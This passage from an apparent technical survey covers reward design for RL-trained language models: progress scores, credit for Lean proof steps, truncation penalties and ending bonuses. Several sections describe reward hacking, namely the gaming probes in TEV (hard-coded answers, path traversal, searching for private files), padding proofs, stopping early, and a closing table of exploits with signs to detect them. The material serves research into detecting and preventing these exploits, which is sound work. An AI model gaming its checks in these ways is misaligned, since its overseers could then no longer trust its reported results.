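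The main experiment trained agents with PPO for 3,000 episodes and repeated each condition ten times. In the "revised" condition, the language model could rewrite its reward up to three times after short trial runs. It received its earlier code, the results, and warnings about likely faults, such as a high reward with few successes.

| Task | No extra reward | Written once | Revised | Written by hand |
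|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

*Average success rate over the last 100 training episodes.*

The extra rewards helped most when a puzzle had a clear sequence of subgoals and the agent rarely solved it unaided. On LavaGap and FourRooms, every version of the rewards, including the handwritten one, lowered the success rate. Rewards written in a single attempt were also very unreliable. On the larger DoorKey puzzle, success rates with these rewards had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the ten runs.

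The gain from revision is harder to interpret because the revised condition allowed up to 50% more training episodes and its prompt also listed common faults to avoid. When Wang and colleagues supplied only the numerical results, without the list or the warnings, success fell to 68.6% on the larger DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring only the list raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter test with three language models and two puzzles, the one-attempt and revision prompts contained the same guidance, and none of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Telling the language model about reward flooding beforehand may therefore account for much of the benefit.

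These experiments compare ways of writing a reward, but they don't compare repeated bonuses with one-time ones. The case for milestones is based on the flooding example and on the fact that a one-time bonus can't accumulate.

### TEV's progress score

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, apply a progress reward to language-model agents that do long command-line tasks. Their 1,170 training tasks cover seven fields, from data engineering to quantum computing. In one task, the agent has to build a clean database from six months of disordered retail records. The program that generates the task starts from a complete, correct version of the data, which the agent never sees. It writes the input files from that version and corrupts them in recorded ways. The grader can therefore compare the agent's files with the correct result of each stage.

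Each task has a set of checks V. Check v has a weight w_v, and the weights add up to 1. A scoring program gives the current state of the agent's files a partial score between 0 and 1 on each check. The credited score c̃_v(s) is the lowest partial score among check v and all its direct and indirect prerequisites. The potential is

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{v\in V} w_v\,\tilde{c}_v(s)$$

Suppose a task has three checks, each depending on the one before: the table of transactions (weight 0.4), the links between tables (0.3) and the monthly totals (0.3). If the transactions are half right and the other two parts look perfect, a plain weighted sum would be 0.8. The prerequisite rule limits all three scores to 0.5, so the potential is 0.5, and if the transactions were entirely wrong, the totals would score 0.

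The grader scores the files after every turn, and each turn earns a quarter of the change in potential. The untouched files have a potential of zero, so the rewards for the whole attempt add up to

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

where the first term is 1 if the agent submits its work and the final verifier accepts it. Training gives each turn the return-to-go, minus the group's average return-to-go at the same turn number. Because the final potential stays in the sum, a turn's credit now depends on how much progress follows.

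Hu and colleagues give up policy invariance deliberately, since setting the final potential to zero would leave all the rewards in a failing group equal again. Such groups were common in their setting. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3.2% of the tasks with one attempt at each. Hu and colleagues also graded 24 groups of eight attempts at the retail task, half from the untrained model and half from a trained one. None of the 192 attempts passed, but every group contained different progress scores, which ranged from 0.05 to 1. (Work that the agent completes but doesn't submit can score 1 without passing.)

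### When TEV's reward prefers the worse policy

A single passing attempt always earns more than a failing one, 1.25 against at most 0.25. Averages over many attempts can still come out in the wrong order. Let policy 1 pass with probability p₁ and policy 2 with a higher probability p₂, and write λ for the weight on progress. Hu and colleagues show that the reward can prefer policy 1 only if

$$p_2 - p_1 < \frac{\lambda(1-p_1)}{1+\lambda}$$

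This follows from comparing the two averages in the worst case, where policy 1's failures almost complete the task and policy 2's failures achieve nothing. With λ = 0.25, the right-hand side is at most 0.2, which matches the 20% threshold that the break-even formula gives for a safe reward of 0.25 and a full reward of 1.25.

For example, a policy that never passes but always reaches a potential of 0.9 averages a reward of 0.225. A policy that passes 15% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.1875, so the reward favours the policy that never passes. A limit of 20 percentage points is loose for a model that starts with a pass rate of 3%. Hu and colleagues used a weight of 0.25 in every run without tuning it. Lowering it to 0.05 would bring the limit under five points and, with group normalisation, wouldn't weaken the signal in a failing group.

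### Eight gates and 14 probes

The progress score guides training most when no attempt passes, so an error in it could do a lot of harm. Hu and colleagues accept a task only if it passes eight automatic checks, which they call gates.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reward causality | Damaging what a reward component measures lowers that component |
| Exploit resistance | All 14 gaming probes score 0 with both the final verifier and the progress scorer |
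| Role independence | The two solvers, the verifier and the progress scorer share no code |
| Solver agreement | Two separately written solvers produce identical files, which earn full marks |
| Progress validity | Partly correct work scores between 0 and 1; the score rises to 1 along a reference solution and falls when work is undone |
| Metamorphic invariance | Changes that preserve the meaning of a correct output don't affect its grade; outdated outputs fail |
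| Six-seed diversity | At least six random seeds produce different tasks |
| Public-contract hygiene | The prompt and input files contain no answers or grading code |

Each gaming probe is a set of files that imitates one way of cheating. Hu and colleagues' examples are an empty output, the smallest output that fits the required format, a copy of the input, an answer hard-coded for one random seed, path traversal (using file paths to leave the permitted folder), and a search for private files. The doubling ladder described at the start would fail this gate because it gives 0.2 to an empty program.

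A designer can copy this gate with little effort by writing the worst outputs that might earn credit and running the scorer on them before training. However, people choose these test outputs in advance, and the policy may find a strategy during training that nobody thought of.

### What the reward contributed

Training on these tasks with the progress reward raised Qwen3.8-27B's pass rate from 12% to 16% on ALE-CM, a set of 18 expert-written computing and mathematics tasks. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, the rate rose from 4% to 10%. These results combine the effects of the new tasks and the new reward. To isolate the reward's effect, Hu and colleagues trained copies of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the same tasks, each with a different reward, and tested each copy on ALE-CM with five attempts per task.

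| Training | Average graded score | Passes, one attempt | Passes, best of five | GPU-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
| Pass reward only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| TEV reward | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |
| TEV reward, one baseline per rollout | 0.28 | 6% | 6% | 10.9 |
| Current potential paid at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |

Training with the pass reward alone brought no improvement, which fits the argument that the model rarely had a success to learn from. Each step also took nearly twice as much computing time, probably because training discards groups in which every output gets the same reward and samples new ones.

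The evidence that the progress reward leads to more finished work is weak. With 18 tasks, the rise from 6% to 11% is one extra task, and Hu and colleagues list only one random seed. The improvement in the graded score is broader, but that score also gives partial credit, so a model can raise it by getting further on tasks it still fails.

The reward in the last row is based on the level of the potential at every turn, whereas TEV rewards only changes in it. An agent with a nearly complete database therefore gets more reward for each turn it continues. Hu and colleagues found that this reward led to longer attempts, and more of them ran out of context before the agent submitted anything. The same kind of incentive led the grid-world agent to walk in circles.

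### Progressive point matching

TEV needs tasks where a program can check the intermediate states. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one reference solution for each problem. The method breaks this solution into reasoning points, which are intermediate results, such as a proved lemma, that later steps can use without repeating the work behind them. The progress measure φ is the number of these points that the model has reached. Training divides each attempt into segments and rewards each segment for the increase in φ.

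The choice of points determines how closely the model has to follow the reference. The method is close to imitation if every prefix of the reference is a point, and it becomes ordinary training on outcomes if the final answer is the only point.

A correct solution may take a different route from the reference and miss most of its points. Fu and colleagues therefore count a point as reached once the model has reached every point that directly depends on it. Suppose the reference uses a lemma to derive an equation, and the equation to get the answer. A model that finds the equation without proving the lemma gets credit for both, and one that finds the answer another way gets all three points. Without this rule, the second model would get only one point, while an attempt that followed the reference but failed at the last step would get two.

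TEV therefore reduces the credit for later stages when an early one is faulty, whereas point matching gives credit for earlier results when a later one is reached. Each rule suits its task, because totals calculated from a wrong table are useless, but an answer reached without a particular lemma can still be sound. TEV's potential can also fall if the agent overwrites good work, while φ never falls, because a lemma remains available after a later mistake.

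By Proposition 4.1 of the paper, if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, point matching and a pass-or-fail reward have the same optimal policies. In the proof, the segment rewards telescope to φ(s_T), which is at most n, the number of points. Only an attempt that reaches the goal earns all n, so a policy averages n only if it always reaches the goal.

The assumption is strong for the hard problems the method targets. In the example with three points, a policy that always derives the equation but never the answer averages 2, while a policy that answers correctly 60% of the time and otherwise earns nothing averages 1.8. In general, a policy that always earns all but one of n points outscores a policy that earns all n less than (n − 1)/n of the time and otherwise earns nothing. With ten points, that threshold is 90%. TEV's corresponding threshold is 20%, because it gives a separate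 reward of 1 for passing. Adding a similar reward for the final answer would lower the threshold for point matching too. Even where the assumption holds, the proposition doesn't cover how quickly the policy learns, and Shang and colleagues' results show that a reward can slow learning even when the right output scores highest.

Fu and colleagues make a separate argument for crediting segments. They analyse problems with n intermediate points, each of which the model reaches with probability p once it has reached the prerequisites. They estimate the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of its average relative to its random variation. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). If φ is a single score for the whole attempt, the ratio shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, under some further conditions. When p is 0.5, doubling n from 10 to 20 reduces the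 first ratio by a factor of 32 and the second by a factor of 1.4. With credit for each segment, the ratio stays roughly constant if the points form a single chain and grows in proportion to √n if they are independent.

Their experiments support this for longer problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-Infinite, a generator of arithmetic word problems with adjustable length, and used a Gemini model to judge which points each quarter of an attempt had reached. The table shows success rates after 400 million training tokens.

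| Training | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Reward for logically correct segments | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Point matching, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, credit per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Segment credit did slightly worse than the pass-or-fail reward on the shortest problems, but it was the only version to make substantial progress on the longest. A reward for logical correctness did poorly throughout, perhaps because a segment can be correct without bringing the model closer to the answer.

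The results on ordinary mathematics are mixed. After training on the Polaris problem set, the point-matching model solved 25.8% of the training problems in a single attempt, compared with 20.3% for GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. It also scored higher than GRPO on problems from the 2025 HMMT competition (37.9% vs. 35.4%), but lower on the 2025 AIME (53.5% vs. 56.0%).

Point matching did better on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 16 attempts, where it beat every alternative that Fu and colleagues tried, including a method that starts the model partway through the reference solution. When they tested the models with up to 16,000 tokens per answer, the model trained with a limit of 4,000 outperformed the one trained with a limit of 8,000, which had learned to guess early. They suggest that the 8,000-token limit allowed occasional successes and so rewarded rushing to an answer,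 while at 4,000 tokens success was impossible and all the reward came from intermediate points.

This approach also depends on how accurately the judge scores progress. To test a judge without labelled data, Fu and colleagues gave the model increasingly long portions of the reference solution and let it continue from each. If the judge is accurate, the model's success rate should rise with the judge's progress score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.856 with their chosen judge prompt and 0.768 with a standard grading prompt.

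### Credit for each step of a Lean proof

Formal proofs do not need a judge. The proof assistant Lean checks mathematical proofs written in its own language. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which tactics contain errors. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns these reports into rewards.

If the whole proof is valid, every tactic earns 1. Otherwise, each tactic before the first error earns a fixed amount d₁, and the faulty tactic and everything after it earn d₂. The later tactics count as failures even if Lean reports no errors in them, because the model wrote them to continue an invalid proof. Training subtracts the group's average pass rate from each tactic's reward and adds the result to the advantage of the tactic's first token. All tokens also receive the usual GRPO advantage for the whole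 proof.

Suppose a proof has five tactics and fails at the third, with illustrative values of d₁ = 0.2 and d₂ = −0.2. If every proof in the group fails, the first two tactics get +0.2 and the last three get −0.2, so the group provides a training signal that the pass-or-fail reward alone would not. If half of the group succeeds, the first two tactics get −0.3 and the last three get −0.7. Training then discourages the sound steps in a failed proof, though less than the faulty ones.

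Kim and Yun also considered crediting each tactic with the sum of later rewards, but found that this made training unstable. They describe their final scheme as approximating potential-based shaping, where the potential is the chance that the proof so far can be completed. The approximation fails when a tactic is valid but does nothing to finish the proof, which Kim and Yun note can happen in Lean. Such a tactic leaves the chance of completion unchanged, so true shaping would give it no reward, but their scheme gives it d₁. If d₁ is positive, a model that can't finish a proof could learn to pad it with these tactics.

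The table shows the share of theorems that two models proved in at least one of 32 or 64 attempts, before and after this training.

| Model and attempts | MiniF2F: before | MiniF2F: after | ProofNet: before | ProofNet: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, 32 | 55.9% | 57.1% | 17.2% | 18.6% |
| STP-Lean, 64 | 56.7% | 59.2% | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP, 32 | 54.9% | 56.3% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
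| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP, 64 | 57.2% | 57.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |

Seven of the eight scores rose by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. These gains include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved. Kim and Yun report that tactic-level credit also beat training on outcomes alone in most settings, so its contribution is probably positive but smaller than the gains in the table.

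## Rewarding a proper ending

Progress credit doesn't ensure that the model finishes its output. An agent in Hu and colleagues' tasks could earn full progress credit for files it never submitted, and a model that reasons correctly until it reaches the token limit may never give an answer. A designer can reward endings, penalise truncation or leave truncated rollouts out of training, but rewarding every ending can teach the model to stop too soon.

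### How a rollout ends

A rollout ends properly when the model produces something that the training software recognises as an ending.

| Ending | What happens | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stop token | The model emits the end-of-sequence token | The output may contain no answer |
| Closed answer | The model closes a tag or puts its final answer in a box | The model may keep writing |
| Submit action | The agent calls a tool such as "submit" or "done" | The agent may finish the work but never make the call |
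| Truncation | The rollout reaches its limit of tokens or turns | The answer is usually missing |

These endings can overlap. A model might close its code block but keep explaining the program until the software cuts it off. The verifier could still extract and run the program, so the designer has to decide whether the response counts as properly ended.

A truncated rollout with no answer is harder to score. It may contain sound reasoning that needed another 200 tokens, or it may be a loop that would never have ended. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a modified version of GRPO, warns that penalising every truncated rollout adds noise to training, because a model can lose reward for sound reasoning that is merely long.

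### When stopping early earns more

Suppose a model partway through a problem has a 0.20 chance of being correct if it answers now. If it continues, it reaches the token limit a quarter of the time, and otherwise it finishes with a 0.30 chance of being correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, answering now earns 0.20 on average and continuing earns 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225.

A bonus of b for any proper ending adds b to the first average but only 0.75b to the second. The two averages are equal when 0.25b = 0.025, so b = 0.10. With a larger bonus, stopping has the higher average even though stopping produces fewer correct answers.

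| Treatment of endings | Stop now | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward for truncation | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| Bonus of 0.05 for any ending | 0.250 | 0.263 |
| Bonus of 0.10 for any ending | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Bonus of 0.20 for any ending | 0.400 | 0.375 |
| Penalty of 0.5 for truncation | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Truncated rollouts excluded | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Bonus of 0.20 for correct endings only | 0.240 | 0.270 |

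*Average reward. With exclusion, the average covers only the rollouts that finish.*

A penalty for truncation has the same effect as a bonus of the same size for ending at all, because the two rewards differ only by a constant. A penalty of 0.5 is therefore five times the break-even value in this example. Excluding truncated outputs, by contrast, is too lenient, because it gives the model no reason to avoid the length limit.

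A bonus for correct endings doesn't affect the choice here, because it multiplies both averages by 1.2. If an answer must end properly to count as correct, rewarding correctness already rewards a proper ending.

### Fixed penalties

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to use tools safely. They gave a fixed reward of −0.5 to any rollout that didn't reach its stop condition, because they considered incomplete rollouts unreliable to grade. A finished rollout got a score from −1 to 1, based on yes-or-no criteria such as whether the agent called a required tool, and lost 0.6 if its final response contained no reasoning.

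Some finished rollouts therefore earn less than truncated ones. A finished rollout that meets a weighted share p of its criteria scores 2p − 1, apart from special penalties for breaking strict criteria. To beat truncation, p must exceed 25%, or 55% if the rollout contains no reasoning. An agent that expects to do worse than that would earn more by running out of tokens. Lowering the truncation score to −1.6 would remove this incentive but strengthen the incentive to stop early.

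Loye and colleagues didn't test the penalty separately, but one of their baselines combined the same −0.5 penalty with a simple safe-or-unsafe judgement. All three GLM-4.7-Flash runs trained with this baseline collapsed, mostly into repetitive text or a failure to call tools. The full set of criteria didn't cause such a collapse, so the penalty alone was not enough to keep the outputs usable.

Some early projects in reinforcement learning from human feedback also gave a fixed low score to outputs without a stop token. More recently, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) penalises a missing answer more than a wrong one, giving 1 for a correct boxed answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for none. By the break-even formula, a model that can always box a wrong guess should attempt a full solution only if its chance of finishing correctly is more than one in three, assuming that failed attempts have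 no boxed answer. If a missing answer also earned −1, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

### Leaving truncated rollouts out

Exclusion, often called overlong filtering, removes truncated rollouts from the policy update. It avoids penalising sound but unfinished reasoning, but it also changes what training optimises. If C is the event that a rollout finishes, the training objective becomes the average reward among finished rollouts:

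$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,\mathbf{1}_C]}{P(C)}$$

Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its rollouts and gets 60% of those right, for an overall success rate of 54%. Another finishes only 10% and gets 80% of those right, for an overall rate of 8%. Excluding unfinished rollouts favours the second policy, because it then scores 80% against the first policy's 60%.

*EasyPPO* (2026) reports this failure in PPO training. When training excluded truncated rollouts from updates to both the policy and the baseline network, the reward among finished rollouts rose, but nearly all rollouts eventually reached the limit and the overall reward stayed low. Without any exclusion, the reward collapsed repeatedly. The paper proposes excluding truncated rollouts only from the policy's update, while still training the baseline on them. The baseline then reflects their low reward, so finished rollouts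 get a positive advantage on average.

The choice of baseline matters in the same way under GRPO. Suppose four of eight rollouts reach the limit, two finish with a correct answer and two with a wrong one. The next table shows the advantages of the finished rollouts before division by the standard deviation.

| Group mean | Each correct rollout | Each wrong rollout | Sum over finished rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
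| Counts truncated rollouts as 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.00 |
| Leaves them out | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

The first version still encourages finishing, even though the truncated rollouts don't enter the update directly. The second doesn't.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, tested which failed rollouts to exclude. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a target of about 4,000 tokens. The model could write up to about 16,000 tokens, so the verifier could still check whether an overlong answer was correct.

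| Short, correct | Long, correct | Short, wrong | Long, wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Baseline |
| 1 | 0 | Excluded | Excluded | Length collapsed after 400 steps |
| 1 | Excluded | Excluded | 0 | Similar collapse |
| 1 | Excluded | 0 | Excluded | Overlong, mostly wrong outputs after 200 steps |
| 1 | Excluded | 0 | 0 | Longer outputs and higher scores than the baseline |

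In both collapses, every rollout that earned a reward was short and every rollout that earned zero was long, so the model could learn to shorten its answers without making them more accurate. Short wrong answers have to stay in the update so that length alone doesn't separate rewarded rollouts from unrewarded ones. Excluding all long rollouts led to the same drift towards the limit as in *EasyPPO*.

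Wu and colleagues got the best balance between accuracy and length from the simplest alternative, which was to stop generation at 4,000 tokens and give zero reward to anything unfinished. Failed rollouts were then much closer in length to successful ones, so length became a weaker predictor of reward.

Exclusion has worked in other settings. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares it with a negative reward for truncation at several stages of mathematics training. Exclusion helped in the first stage, when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, but the negative reward worked better in the last, when it was about 32,000. A likely reason is that a tight limit cuts off many sound solutions, while a solution still unfinished after 32,000 tokens has usually gone wrong.

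Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, also excluded outputs without a usable answer, by giving them zero advantage. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read a transcript and put its estimated probability of reward hacking in a box, and an output was usable if that probability was readable. On data from a source held out of training, the share of truncated outputs still fell from 42% to 34.1%, and the share with a readable probability rose from 61% to 67.5%. Exclusion therefore doesn't always push a model towards the length limit, although almost a third of the outputs were still unusable.

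### DAPO's sliding penalty

A fixed penalty treats an answer that ends just before the limit very differently from one that would have ended just after it. *DAPO* proposes a penalty that grows gradually as the output approaches the limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) restates it for different limits. For an output of length L, a maximum length L_max and a penalty window of L_s tokens, the penalty is

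$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 0, & L \le L_{\max} - L_s \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_s) - L}{L_s}, & L_{\max} - L_s < L \le L_{\max} \\[8pt] -1, & L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

If the first 16,384 tokens carry no penalty and the penalty window covers the next 4,096, the maximum length is 20,480 tokens. An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the window and loses 0.5. Later projects have used smaller settings. In *ReSPO* (2026), the penalty starts after 4,096 tokens and reaches −1 at 8,192, while *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* uses a window of 2,048 tokens.

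DAPO's correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the largest length penalty is half the gap between the two rewards. The table shows the totals for the example above.

| Length | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 tokens or fewer | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 tokens | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 tokens | 0 | −2 |

A correct answer at the limit still earns more than a short wrong one. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same formula would remove that margin, because a correct answer at the limit would earn 0, the same as a short wrong one. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* therefore halves the penalty in this case. A truncated rollout then earns −0.5, and the premature-stopping problem returns.

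The length penalty adds to any penalty for not finishing. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* gives a rollout that reaches the limit without a boxed answer −2 for the missing answer and another −1 for its length. The extra −1 raises the break-even chance of success from one in three to one in two, even if successful solutions finish before the length penalty starts.

A designer can check these interactions in the configuration file before training. NVIDIA's training library documentation page, *nemo_rl.algorithms.reward_functions*, lists the maximum length, window and penalty size as separate settings, along with an option called "stop_properly_penalty_coef".

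Neither the sliding penalty nor exclusion was effective when *VL Norm* (2025) tested them on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, with a 3-billion-parameter model. Exclusion produced the longest responses. The sliding penalty produced the shortest, and the paper suggests that these short responses limited both exploration and performance.

### DLER and plain truncation

The simplest approach is to stop generation at the target length and give zero reward to any unfinished answer. Earlier attempts to shorten reasoning this way often lowered accuracy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that three faults in the optimisation methods were to blame, and that plain truncation works well once they are fixed. They trained two DeepSeek-R1 models on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 16 rollouts per problem.

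The first concerns GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. Tighter limits made the advantages vary more and their estimates less reliable. Liu and colleagues still subtract the group mean from each reward to get A, as Dr. GRPO does, but they then normalise A over the whole batch:

$$A_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

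In their comparison on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy kept falling under ordinary GRPO. With batch normalisation, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three percentage points higher at a similar length.

The second fault was that the upper clipping limit often affected words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to start a new line of reasoning. These made up only about 1% of tokens, but clipping them reduced the variety of solutions the model tried. Raising the limit let training reinforce them.

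The third was a shortage of informative groups. Early in training, all 16 rollouts earned zero on nearly half of the problems, mainly because the rollouts were too long. Later, all 16 were correct on nearly 40% of problems. Liu and colleagues discarded both kinds of group and sampled replacements. Without this step, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to easy problems, which they say taught the model to be too brief. But the advantages in an all-correct group are at or near zero, so training on these groups can't directly shorten responses much. Discarding them may have helped mainly by leaving more room in each batch for hard problems, which need longer answers.

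The table shows the results, along with those for a third model, a Llama-based Nemotron that they trained with a limit of 6,000 tokens.

| Model | AIME 2024: before | AIME 2024: after | MATH: before | MATH: after | Average tokens: before | Average tokens: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% | 34.4% | 84.3% | 87.0% | 10,499 | 2,466 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% | 55.6% | 93.6% | 94.2% | 7,747 | 2,405 |
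| Nemotron 8B | 66.4% | 63.5% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 5,996 | 2,735 |

*Average tokens cover five mathematics benchmarks.*

Scores on the other three benchmarks rose for all three models. The 7B model's gain on AIME is only about one more correct answer in 480 (30 problems with 16 attempts each), so its accuracy there is about the same, at less than a third of the overall length. Some of the gains may also come from the further training on mathematics rather than from the length limit.

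The Nemotron model lost almost three points on AIME. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to public training problems that were too easy for the model. They recovered the lost accuracy by keeping only the largest 25% of the changes to the model's weights, scaling them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME and used an average of 3,237 tokens.

They also tried several more elaborate length penalties with the same optimisation. These changed the balance between accuracy and length but didn't improve on plain truncation at a given length. Training with truncation also took less compute, because generation stopped at the limit.

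### What else a length penalty changes

A model can learn to be brief in ways that mathematics scores don't show. In a small, informal experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with the reward

$$R = C\,(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z))$$

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and z measures how long the response is compared with the other correct responses in its group. The function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.4, a correct response of average length earns 0.8 and a wrong response earns 0 at any length. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition held up.

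The researchers then gave the model a text of 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model was right 94% of the time and usually checked every word. The trained model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it checked whole paragraphs at once and found nothing wrong. With about 100 attempts per model, the difference is suggestive but not conclusive, and it also includes the effect of the mathematics training itself. When the prompt asked for a step-by-step check, the trained model went back to checking word by word.

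They also asked a more heavily compressed version to move one method out of a Python class and return the complete code. On two tasks, it made the important edits but often failed to copy the later methods, which needed no changes. Performance recovered when the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need a change.

On 2,500 prompts about fraud and deception, the version trained with the length penalty gave more curt refusals and fewer explained ones than a version trained without it. There was no clear change in errors, tone or the amount of information on 100 ordinary chat prompts.

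One favourable change was that the model became more likely to acknowledge in its reasoning that it had relied on a hint. The researchers tested this by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases in which it changed the model's answer. Earlier work had found the opposite, but it had counted mentions of the hint, whereas this test required the reasoning to depend on it. The researchers found no convincing explanation for the increase.

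These side effects appeared even though the length penalty applied only to correct answers. Restricting the penalty this way can't prevent the model from using riskier shortcuts on other tasks.

### Endings for agents

An agent can complete a task without ending the episode, so a termination reward can add something that the reward for success doesn't cover. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Replan for Error Recovery*, trained a small vision-language model to direct a simulated robot arm. The model chooses among four actions: pick, place, home (which moves the arm out of the way) and done. The outcome part of their reward is

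$$R = 0.7g + 0.2\,g\,v + 0.1\,D$$

where g is the share of the remaining task that the agent completes, v is a speed score from 0 to 1, and D is 1 only if the task is complete and the agent calls done.

If the task is to move four objects, the agent needs nine turns (a pick and a place for each object, then done). The speed score falls from 1 at nine turns to 0 at the limit of 12. An agent that moves everything earns 1 if it calls done on its ninth turn, but 0.7 if it never calls done.

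An agent that has moved three objects in six turns can call done and earn 0.675. If it continues, it will either finish and earn 1 or, in this example, run out of turns with three objects in place and earn 0.525. Continuing earns more on average if the agent's chance of finishing is above 32%. If any use of done earned the 0.1, stopping would earn 0.775 and the threshold would rise to 53%.

The outcome makes up only a quarter of the reward for each turn. A separate part gives credit for a valid action and, on a done turn, for a completed task. Training then compares each done turn only with other done turns in the batch, so a premature done gets a lower advantage than a correct one, even though both are valid actions.

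Wang and colleagues measured strict success, which requires the agent to complete the task without errors and call `done`. Reinforcement learning raised it from 10.64% to 20.89%, but only to 11.78% without the outcome reward. Removing the outcome reward takes away the credit for progress and speed as well as the termination reward. The share of episodes without a handling error also fell, from 62.41% to 49.57%, so missing `done` calls probably explain only part of the difference.

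### How large a bonus, and what to record

For most text outputs, it is best to start without a separate bonus for ending properly. The verifier should require a proper ending for full credit and give zero to truncated rollouts. For agents that can complete a task without ending the episode, the designer can add a small bonus for ending it after success.

A bonus for any ending is worth considering only if the model almost never finishes. Let c_stop and c_cont be the chances of a correct answer if the model stops now or continues, counting truncated rollouts as failures. Let e_stop and e_cont be the chances of a proper ending. If continuing produces more correct answers but fewer proper endings, the average reward still favours continuing as long as

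$$b < \frac{c_{\text{cont}} - c_{\text{stop}}}{e_{\text{stop}} - e_{\text{cont}}}$$

In the earlier example, the limit is (0.225 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.10. Using half of this value leaves some room for error, but the limit is hard to measure. Each task has its own limit, and distinguishing success rates of 0.20 and 0.225 with reasonable confidence takes more than 2,000 rollouts of each kind.

GRPO can amplify even a tiny bonus because it divides by the group's standard deviation, so the designer should pair the bonus with a method that doesn't. The bonus should require at least a readable answer, and the designer should remove it once most rollouts end properly.

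During training, the designer should record how often each kind of ending occurs, along with the success rates among all rollouts and among finished ones. If the model in the earlier example learns to stop early, its completion rate rises from 75% to 100% while its success rate among finished rollouts falls from 30% to 20%. The failure in *EasyPPO* shows the opposite pattern, with fewer rollouts finishing and a higher success rate among those that do. Recording the lengths of correct and wrong outputs separately can also reveal a collapse like those Wu and colleagues observed.

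Periodic tests should use several length limits. Wu and colleagues found that a strong length penalty gave the best results with a limit of about 2,000 tokens but damaged the model's reasoning at 32,000. Letting a sample of truncated rollouts continue past the training limit is also useful. If many of them reach correct answers, the limit is cutting off sound work, and raising it may help more than changing the reward.

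## How policies exploit the reward, and how to catch it

A policy can exploit a reward in at least five ways. It can settle for a safe middle level of partial credit, pass a check without doing the work the check is meant to verify, repeat an action that earns a bonus, end the episode too early or not at all, or interfere with the final check. Each shows up differently in the training logs and needs a different fix.

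| Exploit | Sign in the logs | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Settling on a safe middle level | Rollouts pile up at one level while full successes stay flat or fall | Lower that level's reward, or switch to a binary reward |
| Passing a check without the work | One level's pass rate rises but later levels don't follow | Add a gate, or make the check stricter |
| Repeating a bonus | Total reward and number of steps rise together | Give the bonus once, or reward only net progress |
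| Ending early or never | Lengths gather at one extreme | Restrict credit for endings to correct outputs |
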